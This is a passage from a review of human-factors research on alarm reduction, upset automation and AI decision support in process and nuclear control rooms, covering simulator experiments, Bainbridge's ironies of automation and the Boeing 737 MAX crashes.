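The operators' opinions were much clearer. Ten of the 12 ranked the large cut first, and all 12 ranked no reduction last. They said important alarms were easier to find when fewer alarms were shown. Ten also preferred suppression to a second list, which they thought could distract them or lead someone to read the wrong list. The operators did not notice any important information missing in the 16 scenarios. But several said they mainly noticed the benefit after a disturbance was over, which may help explain why showing fewer alarms did not improve their performance.

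### Why did performance barely change?

The study had only six crews, and each combination of display and alarm reduction had only 12 runs, spread over scenarios of very different difficulty, so it could have missed a modest benefit. But if there were such a benefit, scores would probably still have tended to rise with each cut in alarms, whereas they were worst with the moderate cut.

The crews more likely made up for differences between the alarm systems. When there were many alarms, many operators stopped reading the list and used the tiles or the process diagrams. One said he stopped using the alarm system once he recognised the disturbance. If operators were already ignoring the extra alarms, removing them would have saved little time, as the workload account predicts.

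The crews' ratings offer some support for this. With tile displays, crews rated the easier scenarios as less demanding on their attention when alarms were reduced, but not the harder ones. The researchers suggested that crews in the harder scenarios were relying on other sources of information. They proposed testing some crews without an alarm system and others with only an alarm system, to find out how much difference alarms make.

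The version with no reduction was also better than many real alarm systems. The researchers followed official design guidance, coloured alarms by priority, tested the displays in advance and deliberately avoided bad designs. The simulator also had good overview screens and trend graphs. The experiment therefore shows that reduction adds little to a good control room, but it is much weaker evidence about a bad one. A plant with a single scrolling list and poor process screens might gain much more from the same cut, because its operators would have fewer alternatives to the alarm list.

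Another possibility is that the number of alarms is the wrong thing to change. If a strong version of the clutter account were right, removing three-quarters of the alarms should have made a large difference, so the results count against it. But they do not confirm the significance account, because none of the scenarios was designed so that the software would hide the best clue, which is the case where the two accounts differ most.

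Changes to the whole interface have sometimes produced larger gains. Buddaraju cites a 2005 study in which operators with a redesigned interface took 41 per cent less time to deal with upsets. Another Nuclear Regulatory Commission study found that crews had a lighter workload after a conventional control room gained an advanced alarm system, computer-based procedures and graphic displays. That study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the alarm system.

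The most convincing of these explanations seems to be that the crews were skilled and had good alternatives to the alarm list. This would also explain why alarm rate mattered in the Louisiana State and Stanton experiments, where responding to alarms was the main task. At Halden, alarms were one source of information among many.

### Reducing alarms in routine operation

The case for reducing alarms is strongest when the plant is running normally. Stopping a chattering alarm or clearing a stale one removes almost no information. It also reduces interruptions and makes the remaining alarms more believable.

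Operators may not respond any faster to each remaining alarm, since the Louisiana State students did equally well with one alarm in ten minutes and with ten. The benefits of trust and fewer interruptions would take weeks or months to appear, so short experiments can't measure them well. Fixing a chattering alarm carries so little risk that plants do not need to wait for that evidence.

### What reduction can hide in an unforeseen fault

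The choice is harder in a major upset. EPRI's *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), a report from the American electricity industry's research institute, says that a serious nuclear upset sets off hundreds of alarms within minutes and that operators typically have to ignore them at first. Removing alarms that nobody has time to read would at least spare operators the horn and the repeated acknowledgements, and it might make the alarm list useful again.

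But every rule for hiding alarms depends on an assumption about how the plant will fail. In the blocked strainer example, one rule hides the low-flow alarm whenever the first pump stops, because the stopped pump normally explains the low flow. Suppose the strainer is only partly blocked, so the standby pump starts and keeps running but delivers very little water. The operator sees that one pump has stopped and the other has taken over, as it should. The rule hides the only sign that the standby pump is delivering too little water, and the next warning comes when the reactor overheats.

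An engineer who thought of this case could easily make the rule hide low flow only when neither pump was running. But engineers cannot think of every case, and operators have probably never practised the faults that engineers overlook.

Hiding expected alarms can also remove a useful check. The Finnish operators said that after a reactor shutdown they use many alarms to confirm that equipment has responded correctly. If one of the usual messages is missing, a valve may have failed to close. If the software hides all these messages, operators cannot notice that one is missing, although the software could instead raise an alarm when an expected response does not occur.

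Keeping suppressed alarms on another screen reduces these risks, and the Finnish operators wanted that option. But it would not help much with the partly blocked strainer, because the operator would have no reason to check that screen.

EPRI recommends a more cautious approach for plants that lack the resources to review every alarm. Engineers compare the alarm records of several shutdowns, identify the alarms that usually occur, and highlight any others during the next shutdown. The usual alarms stay available, so in the strainer example the low-flow alarm would remain on the list even if nobody had foreseen the fault, though a busy operator could still overlook it.

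## Does automating the operator's tasks relieve the overload?

The Finnish crews at Halden may have gained little from shorter alarm lists because they had already stopped reading the extra alarms. Operators cannot skip tasks such as closing valves and stopping pumps, so automating those tasks might help them more. In the best experiment on the question, software that carried out most of the actions in a chemical plant upset reduced both the operators' workload and the amount of gas the plant burned off, while removing nearly all the alarms reduced only the workload. However, the experiment tested a valve fault while the software worked correctly. When automation itself fails, people who depend on it often do worse than people who had less of it.

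### The argument for automating tasks

The workload account leads to an argument in four steps:

1. During an upset, operators have more work than time.
2. Automation takes over some of the work.
3. Operators spend the time they gain on the fault.
4. With more time for the fault, they find it sooner and limit the damage.

Automating the operator's tasks could free much more time for diagnosis. Suppose an upset requires 120 moves, such as closing a valve or stopping a pump, and each takes ten seconds. The moves take 20 minutes, so an operator who has 25 minutes before something breaks has five minutes to find out what went wrong. If software makes all but eight of the moves, the operator spends 80 seconds on them and has more than 23 minutes left.

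This assumes that nobody has to watch the software. If the operator does check its work, then:

time saved = number of automated moves × (time to make a move − time to check one)

At five seconds a check, half of the saving disappears. If checking a move takes as long as making it, automation saves nothing.

Operators run out of time in some upsets, as they did in the last minutes at Milford Haven. But when they have misread the situation, as at Three Mile Island, more time helps only if someone uses it to reconsider.

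### How upset automation works

Upset automation, also called "safe park", is software that carries out the standard steps for bringing a disturbed plant to a safe state. Engineers typically build the program from the written emergency procedure. When a particular event occurs, such as a compressor stopping, the program sends commands to valves and pumps in a set order. It can check the return signal from each device before continuing, and it can leave some decisions to the operator.

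In the blocked strainer example, such a program could shut off the reactor's feed as soon as both cooling pumps had stopped, several minutes before the safety system did. It would not find the blocked strainer, but shutting off the feed is the right response whatever stopped the pumps. A program can therefore make a plant safe without a diagnosis if the same actions are right for every likely cause.

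Automating stabilisation could also prevent a mistake people make when they have to stabilise a system and diagnose it at the same time. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) cites a study of anaesthetists handling difficult simulated cases. About a third of them undertreated a serious drop in blood pressure because they concentrated too much on finding its cause. If a machine had been holding the pressure up, their search would have done less harm.

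### Eleven ethylene operators

Simonson, Keebler and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations*, tested upset automation with 11 qualified operators on a detailed simulator of an ethylene plant. The operators all worked at one Canadian plant and had between a few months and 30 years of experience, with an average of about seven years. Members of the team also described the work in Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021).

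Each scenario began when a refrigeration compressor stopped. The operator then had to isolate the plant by closing valves, shutting off pumps and sending excess gas to the flare. One valve that should have closed stayed open, although the operator's screen showed it as closed. The operator had to discover this while dealing with the compressor. The faulty valve was different in each scenario, and each operator got the scenarios in a random order.

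The researchers compared runs with and without the upset automation, and with and without state-based alarms. After each run, the operator filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

| Change | Without it | With it | Workload | Flaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upset automation | About 120 moves | About 8 moves | Lower | Lower |
| State-based alarms | About 250 alarms | About 5 alarms | Lower | About the same |

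Flaring wastes material, but the researchers used it mainly to judge how well the operators performed. The simulator recorded the flow of gas to the flare, and the researchers added it up minute by minute from the first alarm until the operator identified the faulty valve. The result therefore combines two things:

gas flared = average flow to the flare × time taken to find the valve

Suppose that without automation, a plant flares ten tonnes a minute for the 20 minutes an operator takes to find the valve, for a total of 200 tonnes. Automation could halve that total by helping the operator find the valve in ten minutes. It could also halve it by isolating the plant faster, so that only five tonnes a minute reach the flare, even if the operator still takes 20 minutes. Only the first case would show that people diagnose better when they have fewer tasks.

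Better diagnosis was probably part of the explanation. The researchers held the plant's feed at a fixed level, so changes in feed could not alter the flow to the flare between runs. Chemical Processing also reports that response time, workload and flaring fell by 35 to 70 per cent, but it does not separate the effects of automation and alarms. The figures exclude gas flared after the operator found the valve, so they do not show how much the whole upset would have cost.

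### What the operators knew beforehand

The researchers told the operators to expect a compressor failure and then a valve failure, without saying which valve, so operators with spare time knew to use it to look for the faulty valve. In a real upset, an operator might see the software working through its steps, find every valve marked as closed, and conclude that all was well. The experiment shows that extra time helps people find a hidden fault when they know there is one, but it is much weaker evidence that they would look for one without being warned.

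The operators also knew the software well, because their plant had installed it about 20 years earlier. That must have made it easier to supervise than a new system. Over that time, most of them had probably dealt with few real compressor failures by hand, so lack of practice could explain some of their worse performance in the manual runs. A plant where operators regularly isolate the equipment themselves might gain less from the software.

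### Two descriptions of one experiment

The research paper and the trade article describe slightly different designs. Simonson and colleagues describe three alarm conditions (no rationalisation, ordinary rationalisation and state-based alarms), each tested with and without automation, for a total of six scenarios. The trade article reports only two alarm conditions, with each operator completing four scenarios.

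The article may leave out ordinary alarm rationalisation. If so, its figures of 250 and five alarms are for the two extremes, and a plant that has already reviewed its alarms should expect a smaller change.

The paper's abstract says that both alarm management and automation significantly affected workload and performance, but the article reports about the same flaring with either set of alarms. The statistical method probably explains this apparent disagreement. The test considered workload and flaring together, so a large effect on workload alone could make the combined result significant. The paper's highlights list better performance and lower workload for automation, but only lower workload for state-based alarms.

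### Why fewer alarms did not reduce flaring

At Reising and Montgomery's figure of 49 seconds each, 250 alarms would take nearly three and a half hours to handle, but the scenarios lasted only 10 to 45 minutes. The operators must have been skipping most of the alarms or dismissing them at a glance, so removing them saved little time. Somebody had to make the 120 moves, however, so automating them removed work that people were actually doing. This helped more than removing the alarms, as the workload account predicts.

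The lower workload ratings still matter, because a screen full of alarms can tire and frustrate even an operator who ignores it, and the NASA-TLX measures frustration too. Some of the operators called the shorter list a "no brainer".

Cutting the alarms by 98 per cent did not noticeably improve performance, which counts against a strong version of the clutter account. The result is weaker evidence against the significance account. The valve's position signal was wrong, so no selection of alarms would have identified the valve directly. A display that compared the flow through each valve with its reported position might have revealed the fault at once, but the researchers did not test one. With only 11 operators, they could also have missed a modest benefit from fewer alarms.

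### Clumsy automation

Earl Wiener, who studied automation in airline cockpits, introduced the term "clumsy automation" in the 1980s for systems that save effort in quiet periods and add work in busy ones. His subject was the flight management computer, which stores the planned route and steers the aircraft along it. The computer reduces pilots' work during the cruise, when they already have little to do. Near the airport, a controller may suddenly assign a different runway, and one of the pilots then has to type in a new approach while the aircraft descends through busy airspace.

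In *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, Casner and Hutchins (2019) drew on experience with airline pilots to consider what training drivers of partly automated cars need. They write that automation sometimes taxed pilots' ability to pay attention and manage distractions that the automation had often introduced.

Upset automation seems to avoid this problem because it does most of its work at the busiest time, but it could still become clumsy if it stopped halfway. Suppose the program has completed 70 of its 120 moves when a pump fails to respond. The operator has to find out which moves the program has made and decide whether to continue by hand, all during an alarm flood. This could be harder than isolating the plant manually from the start, since an operator who had made the first 70 moves would remember most of them.

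Automation can also make faults harder to diagnose. Woods and colleagues describe a computer program that imitated the reasoning of nuclear operators during a fault. To follow events, it had to track when each automatic system would or should start and stop, and what should happen next as a result. Otherwise, it could not distinguish the effects of the fault from those of the automation. Human operators face the same problem, and every automatic system adds to it.

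*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) raises a similar concern about autonomous ships. When the ship hands control to someone on shore, sensor data may arrive faster than that person can take it in, when there is least time to avoid a collision.

### Does more automation mean less work?

Automation clearly reduced workload in the ethylene experiment, but a newer experiment found no such reduction when automation increased from a moderate level to a higher one. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) reports this newer experiment, in which students followed an emergency procedure on a simulated nuclear plant. One version of the software carried out steps only when the student told it to. The other ran largely on its own,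 and the student could step in.

Students rated their workload at 25 out of 100 with the more automated version and 22 with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They felt significantly more time pressure with the more automated version (28 compared with 19), probably because the software set the pace. But they also responded about two and a half seconds faster to a second task, so the extra automation may have freed some of their attention.

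Some automation may still be better than none. Students in an earlier experiment without automation rated their workload at 31 on average. But they worked in crews of three and did the steps in a different order, so automation was not the only difference between the two experiments.

The students were beginners working alone, and none of the ratings was high, so the results may not apply to trained operators in a real upset. But they suggest that workload depends on which tasks the software takes over. The ethylene software removed more than a hundred physical moves. In the student experiment, both versions could already carry out the steps, and the main difference was who controlled the timing.

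### Does the saved time go to the fault?

Operators who have more time may not spend it where designers expect. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes a test in which people solved Sudoku puzzles as their main task and stopped to help robots that had failed. When software chose who should help with each failure, the failures lasted 258 seconds on average, compared with 313 when the choice was random. People solved just under 1.4 puzzles a minute in both cases, so faster recovery brought no visible gain on the main task. The software assigned the work rather than doing it, so the test is only a loose parallel to automating an operator's tasks.

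When automation frees up drivers' attention, they sometimes direct it away from the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings as mixed in their review of partly automated driving, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some studies found that people looked away from the road much more often once the automation was on. Some also found that drivers had about as much mental work as when driving by hand.

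A control room operator in the middle of an upset is less likely to look away, because the emergency is obvious, but telephone calls, other units and requests from managers may also demand their attention. A company might also respond to automation by giving each operator more equipment to supervise. The operator would then be as busy as before and know less about each unit.

Even when operators study the fault, the evidence may not have appeared yet. Woods and colleagues compare two versions of a nuclear accident in which a tube breaks inside a steam generator. In the textbook version, radiation monitors indicate the broken tube almost immediately. In the other, a loss of power has disabled those monitors, and the crew must wait for an abnormal rise in the water level of one steam generator. Experienced crews took much longer to diagnose the second version. Automating their other tasks might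 have helped them notice the rise, but they would still have had to wait for it.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published the classic objection to automating operators' work in her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation". Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they can automate only what they know how to specify. The operator keeps the remaining tasks, which tend to be difficult and unusual and may not fit together into a sensible job.

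The operator also has to watch the automation and take over if it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. If the computer makes decisions faster or with more information than a person can, the operator cannot check each one in real time and can only judge whether the results look reasonable.

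Operators who take over from automation need skills that have faded from lack of practice. By adjusting a process every day, an operator learns how quickly it responds and what its normal variations look like. Operators who only watch have fewer chances to learn this, and they have to take control when the process is already behaving strangely. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs help, may require the most spending on training.

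More than forty years later, researchers still treat these as open problems. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026), a paper on nuclear control rooms, links advanced automation to complacency, to poor performance by people who have been out of the loop, and to confusion about which mode a system is in. All three can reduce situation awareness.

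The ethylene operators could still isolate the plant by hand at a site that had used upset automation for two decades, probably because they trained regularly on a simulator. This suggests that practice can preserve enough skill for a familiar upset. The experiment had no comparison group from a plant without the software, so it cannot show how much skill the operators had lost. Bainbridge's objection is stronger for upsets that nobody has thought to practise.

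### Automation surprises and the Boeing 737 MAX

An automation surprise occurs when an automatic system does something its users did not expect and cannot easily explain. The system may be working as its designers intended.

The crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 is an extreme case. Boeing had added software to its 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated the nose was too high, but had not described the software in the pilots' manual. On this flight the sensor was wrong, so the software kept pushing the nose down, and the captain corrected it more than 20 times. Soon after he handed control to the first officer, the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

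The same faulty sensor also set off several warnings. The captain's control column shook, as it does when an aircraft is about to stall, and the instruments showed that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the unwanted nose-down movement and stop it. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other warnings that a sensor failure would set off. The pilots had to deal with both a small alarm flood and an automatic system that was pushing the nose down.

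Five months later a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people. The pilots knew about the software by then and switched off the motor it used. But they could not turn the backup wheel by hand at the speed they were flying, and they appear to have switched the motor back on.

Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, points out that the automation in these accidents worked as designed but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable data. Upset automation could have the same weakness. In the ethylene simulator, the signal from the faulty valve showed it as closed. A program that relied on that signal would have moved on to the next step, as would an operator who trusted the screen.

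### Better in normal use, worse after a failure

Bainbridge argued mostly from experience and earlier research. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested part of the argument in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later summarised its main prediction in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* as "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall", meaning that more automation should help people while it works but leave them worse off when it fails.

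Automation can be given more authority, for example to act without asking for permission. It can also take over more stages of the work, from gathering information to interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Automation that handles plant upsets is near the top of both scales.

For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and the result. Leaving ties aside, the calculation looks at every pair of automation levels:

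correlation = (pairs where the score rises with automation − pairs where it falls) ÷ all pairs

The correlation can range from −1 to +1. An experiment with three levels has three pairs of levels, and if the score rises in two pairs and falls in one, the correlation is 0.33.

| Outcome | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | −0.34 |
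| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

The pattern fits the prediction and was stronger in experiments that compared software that interprets information with software that also chooses what to do. The correlation for performance after a breakdown was −0.90 in those experiments, though it was based on six of them at most. One explanation is that people who choose the actions themselves have to keep up with what is happening.

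The correlations measure how consistently the results went in the same direction, but not how large the effects were. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Of the 12 that asked participants about their workload, six found that more automation reduced it, four found no effect and two found an increase. In most of the 18 experiments, the participants were students doing simplified tasks.

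Nor does the trade-off mean that a plant should avoid automation. Suppose upset automation prevents ten tonnes of flaring each time it works and causes an extra 490 tonnes each time it fails. It pays for itself as long as:

chance that it works × 10 > chance that it fails × 490

Automation's benefits and harms are equal when the software fails in 2 per cent of upsets. Below that rate, the plant is better off with automation, even though its operators cope badly with the failures. But a failure might cause an explosion instead of more flaring, and engineers may not know how often rare failures will occur.

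### Nuclear crews who did not show the trade-off

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same pattern among licensed nuclear crews in a full simulator. The crews followed procedures using a computer system with four degrees of support, from fully manual to highly automated. While they worked, a relief valve failed to close.

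More automation neither reduced the crews' workload nor made them worse at dealing with the failure. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to what the meta-analysis predicted. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

Jamieson and Skraaning had reached this view over several years. Their 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, listed a series of nuclear simulator experiments going back to 1997. They have also argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so data about one can't be used to predict how people will perform in the other.

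Wickens and colleagues disputed the conclusion, mainly because the valve failed while the software that guided the crews kept working. Software that helps people manage a fault would naturally not make them worse at it. A proper test would have made the software stop or suggest a wrong step. The experiment also did not measure performance when nothing was wrong, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in normal running and performance during a failure.

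They also questioned the test of situation awareness, which asked crews how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews reported feeling further out of the loop as automation increased, as one would expect from the meta-analysis. With only eight crews, the experiment could have missed a real effect.

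Adding data from two more scenarios still revealed no effect on response times or performance, which makes the number of crews less of a concern. The objection about the valve is harder to answer. The experiment is good evidence that experienced crews can use automated procedures and still handle a plant fault, but it provides no evidence of how they would cope if the procedures themselves went wrong.

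The same applies to Simonson and colleagues' experiment, where the hidden fault was also in a valve. In both experiments, people handled a fault in the plant while the automation was working. Neither tested the situation that worried Bainbridge most, in which the automation fails and the operator has to take over.

### What counts as an automation failure?

The dispute is partly about what counts as an automation failure. If automation fails only when it breaks down or gives a wrong output, the stuck valve was not one. But software that cannot finish its task because of a stuck valve is no longer useful to the operator. The 737 MAX software would also be hard to classify, because it did what its designers had specified.

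In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that definitions of automation failure can be too narrow or too broad to help predict how people will perform. Skraaning separates simple failures, such as a programming error or a loss of power, from what he calls systemic ones. In a systemic failure, each automatic system may work as intended, but two of them may counteract each other, or one may compensate for a broken component and so hide the fault from the operator. He lists breakdowns between people and automation separately, for example when a system enters a mode its users do not expect.

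Several researchers responded with their own proposals. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) uses aviation cases to argue that the main problem is displays that do not show pilots what the automation is doing. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offer a second classification to complement the first. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, proposes studying failures of the whole system of people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discusses how the concept of automation failure becomes less useful as researchers include more of that system in it.

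How researchers define automation failure affects what their experiments can prove. If only broken software counts, someone who believes in the trade-off can dismiss most realistic counterexamples. The claim that people do badly when automation fails becomes true by definition if any bad outcome counts as a failure. Researchers can avoid both problems by naming the particular failure they mean and predicting how operators will respond to it.

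A hidden failure is probably more dangerous than a complete breakdown. If upset automation stops and sounds an alarm, the operator knows to take over. If it keeps going after a false signal that a valve is closed, the operator may see no reason to intervene. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis that measured performance after a failure used complete breakdowns, so we may learn little from them about hidden failures. Skraaning's group has begun testing systemic failures on a nuclear simulator. The Norwegian institute where he works listed a second such experiment in the programme of a May 2025 research meeting (IFE, 2025).

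### Keeping operators able to take over

Designers of new reactors can hardly avoid these problems, because they face economic pressure to automate more of the plants' operation, according to *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025). One possible remedy is adaptive automation, which changes how much it does according to conditions such as the operator's workload. Unlike clumsy automation, it would leave people more of the work in quiet periods, when they have time to practise, and take over more in busy ones. A review for the NRC, America's nuclear regulator, says researchers have discussed it as a promising way to prevent complacency and loss of skill. But it also requires operators to keep track of which tasks are theirs at any moment.

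A simpler measure is to rehearse the handover. Trainers could stop the upset automation partway through a simulated emergency, or have it continue past a valve that has not closed, without warning the operators. If the operators then took longer to make the plant safe than they would have taken by hand, the trainers would know how much the plant depended on the software and what its operators needed to practise.

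## Can a machine choose what the operator should see?

Software can help operators without controlling the plant, by picking out important alarms, naming the likely fault or recommending what to do. The operator still takes every action and can reject the advice. In experiments, such software made people faster at handling fairly simple faults, but it made almost no measurable difference in an alarm flood. Nearly all the participants were students, and the most capable of these systems had been trained for the faults used to test it.

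### Diagnostic programs of the 1980s

Engineers who connected diagnostic programs to live plant data in the 1980s found that some of the programs could not keep up. If a reactor shuts down and 200 readings change within a minute, a program that looks for the cause of every change has 200 changes to explain, and more readings will change before it finishes.

Most of those changes are normal after a shutdown. A program that can predict them has far less to explain:

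change to explain = actual reading − reading expected in this situation

The program that imitated the reasoning of nuclear operators needed this kind of model. According to Woods and colleagues, people use one too. They tend to overlook a change they expected, but may notice a reading that stays still when it should be changing.

A model of expected behaviour can detect some faults that nobody has listed. When the strainer in the invented example was only partly blocked, a fixed rule hid the low-flow alarm because the first pump had stopped. A program that predicted a recovery in flow once the standby pump started would have shown the alarm, even if its designers had never thought about strainers. But engineers would have to update the model whenever they modified the plant, and a false signal could still cause errors.

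### Predicting alarms before they sound

A more modest kind of software predicts which alarms are about to sound. In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues tested such predictions with 61 chemical engineering students in Singapore. The students watched a simulated distillation column, which separates lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones, and chose the cause of each fault from a list. Each student worked both with and without the predictions, which appeared an average of 28 seconds before the alarm.

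Students took 124 seconds on average to reach a diagnosis with the predictions and 144 seconds without them. They seem to have started sooner and then thought for about as long. When a pump was failing, for example, they reached a diagnosis 143 seconds after the first prediction or, without predictions, 150 seconds after the first alarm.

The students' diagnoses were no more accurate with predictions. The average score, out of 1, was 0.65 with predictions and 0.70 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The best third of the students scored 0.94 either way, while the weakest third scored 0.46 without predictions and 0.29 with them. That gap accounts for nearly all of the overall difference. It may also be due to chance, since Adhitya and colleagues formed these groups after seeing the scores.

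With predictions, 70 per cent of the graphs the weakest students opened were for readings in alarm, compared with 56 per cent without. Directing their attention to the right readings did not help them work out what the readings meant, which is what the significance account would predict.

A loss of heating oil and a dirty heater set off the same three alarms in the same order, so predicting those alarms sooner could not show which fault had occurred. Students could tell the two apart by the flow of heating oil, which dropped to zero only when the supply was lost, but that reading had no alarm.

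### An AI adviser in a formaldehyde plant

A recommendation system also interprets the fault and shows the operator what to do about it. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of an experiment in which 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and has 80 alarms. The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 23, each with one more kind of support than the last.

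| Group | Alarms | Written procedures | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | All white, with no priorities | On paper | No |
| Rationalised alarms | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| On-screen procedures | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| AI | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

The study calls the change to the alarms rationalisation, but participants mainly saw alarms ranked and coloured by priority, which is much narrower than a full review.

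*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes the AI's two parts. A probabilistic model, built from expert knowledge and the physics of the equipment, detected a fault before the alarm sounded and identified its cause. It then displayed a shortened procedure suited to the plant's current state. A second program, trained by trial and error on the simulator, supplied the exact setting for a valve or cooling system.

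Participants had about an hour of training and then faced three faults:

- The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, so they had to adjust the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand.
- The tank's main nitrogen supply failed. They had to switch to a backup that started slowly, and slow the methanol pump in the meantime to stop the pressure falling too far.
- Part of the cooling system failed in a way that only a worker out in the plant could repair. They had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during an alarm flood.

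### Faster on the simpler faults

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) analysed the results of 87 participants and compared each group with the next. In both tank faults, the AI group reacted sooner, restored the pressure faster and had fewer alarms than the group with on-screen procedures. In the second fault, it also chose more accurate settings and kept the tank in a safer condition.

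An adviser that detects a fault before the first alarm gives people more time to respond, as the predictions did in Singapore. The adviser in this study also told them what to do, so they had less to work out. But the proportion of participants who failed did not differ significantly between these two groups for any of the faults. Almost everyone succeeded with the first fault, which left little room for improvement.

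The other kinds of support had smaller effects on the tank faults. Participants with coloured alarms had fewer alarms than the baseline group in the first fault and did no better in the second. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen sped up responses in the first fault. In the second, it led to fewer poor performances but also fewer very good ones.

### What happened in the alarm flood

During the alarm flood, the only significant difference between the AI group and the group with on-screen procedures was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. It is unclear whether this is an improvement. Amazu and colleagues sometimes treat it as better alarm management, but elsewhere suggest that people who acknowledge many alarms may have failed to see which one is critical.

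Colouring the alarms by priority had a clearer effect. Participants with coloured alarms failed less often than the baseline group and kept the reactor under control for longer. Moving the procedures to the screen did not improve performance further, and the only significant change was that participants acknowledged fewer alarms.

These results need some caution because the researchers made nearly 100 comparisons, and about five could look significant by chance. The difference in failures between the coloured and baseline groups is modestly significant and could be due to chance, but the result for how long the groups kept control is stronger.

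The researchers also used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in the flood. The group with the highest estimated chance differed between the two models.

| Group | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22% | 31% |
| Rationalised alarms | 52% | 38% |
| On-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| AI | 31% | 45% |

A Bayesian network links variables by probabilities, and this one could estimate a separate effect for each group. The regression appears to have treated the groups as numbers from 1 to 4 with a single coefficient, which assumes that each added kind of support shifts the odds of success in the same direction by the same amount. The regression could therefore hardly have shown the AI group doing worse than the group with coloured alarms and paper procedures, even if that had happened in the experiment.

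The network avoids that assumption, but its estimates are based on just over 20 people per group. In groups of that size, a gap between 52 and 31 per cent could easily arise by chance, and the researchers did not test the difference between those two groups. They conclude that coloured alarms with paper procedures worked best in the most complex situation. They may be right, but only one of their two models supports this. In both models, the baseline group did worst.

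### Why the advice helped so little

The participants' behaviour suggests some reasons. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that many people in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to follow a procedure properly. Others did not notice its suggestions at first, or skipped important steps when they followed them.

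The AI's advice was largely a shorter version of the procedures. People who tried to follow both sometimes became confused and thought the two conflicted, and some then stopped using the AI. An AI adviser can therefore give people more to read if they want to check its advice, even though it saves reading for those who trust it.

The flood also tested whether choosing the right alarm is enough. A supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and leave the others. Although the choice was correct and came from someone with authority, none of them concentrated only on that alarm, and the others kept drawing their attention. This favours the clutter account, because hiding the other alarms might have helped participants follow the instruction. They may also have doubted that they could safely ignore so many alarms, in which case they needed a reason as well as an instruction.

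Based on these observations, Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators rely on their own judgement first and call up the AI's suggestions only when they need them. This would reduce confusion and help operators keep their skills. But it works only if operators know when they need help. The crew at Three Mile Island were confident that the reactor had plenty of water, so they would have had little reason to ask.

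Woods and colleagues anticipated this kind of proposal in 1998. They observed that developers often calm fears about a new system by calling it a supporting tool that people may use as a backup. Even when its use is optional, a new system can change how people divide their attention and what they need to know.

### Lower workload, with signs of lower awareness

Abbas and colleagues studied 47 people who had on-screen procedures, comparing those who also had the AI with those who did not. The plant, the faults and the two set-ups match those of the last two groups in the larger experiment, so the study is probably a second analysis of largely the same data.

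People with the AI reacted and recovered faster, chose more accurate settings and rated their workload lower, but the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. The analysis averaged each person's results over the three faults, so it could show a benefit even if the AI helped only in the two tank faults and not in the flood.

The abstract's claim that situation awareness increased contradicts the detailed results, in which the AI group scored lower on both measures. The lower scores would fit the usual finding that people keep track of less when automation does more. Eye-tracking also showed that the AI group looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures.

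But the scores may not be comparable. During the faults, the researchers asked most participants which alarm they would check first and why it had sounded, but they asked the AI group what the AI's suggestion was about and whether it was clear. The AI group also got its first question as early as the second minute, while many of the others got theirs around the sixth. Two people who understood the plant equally well could have scored differently because they were asked different questions.

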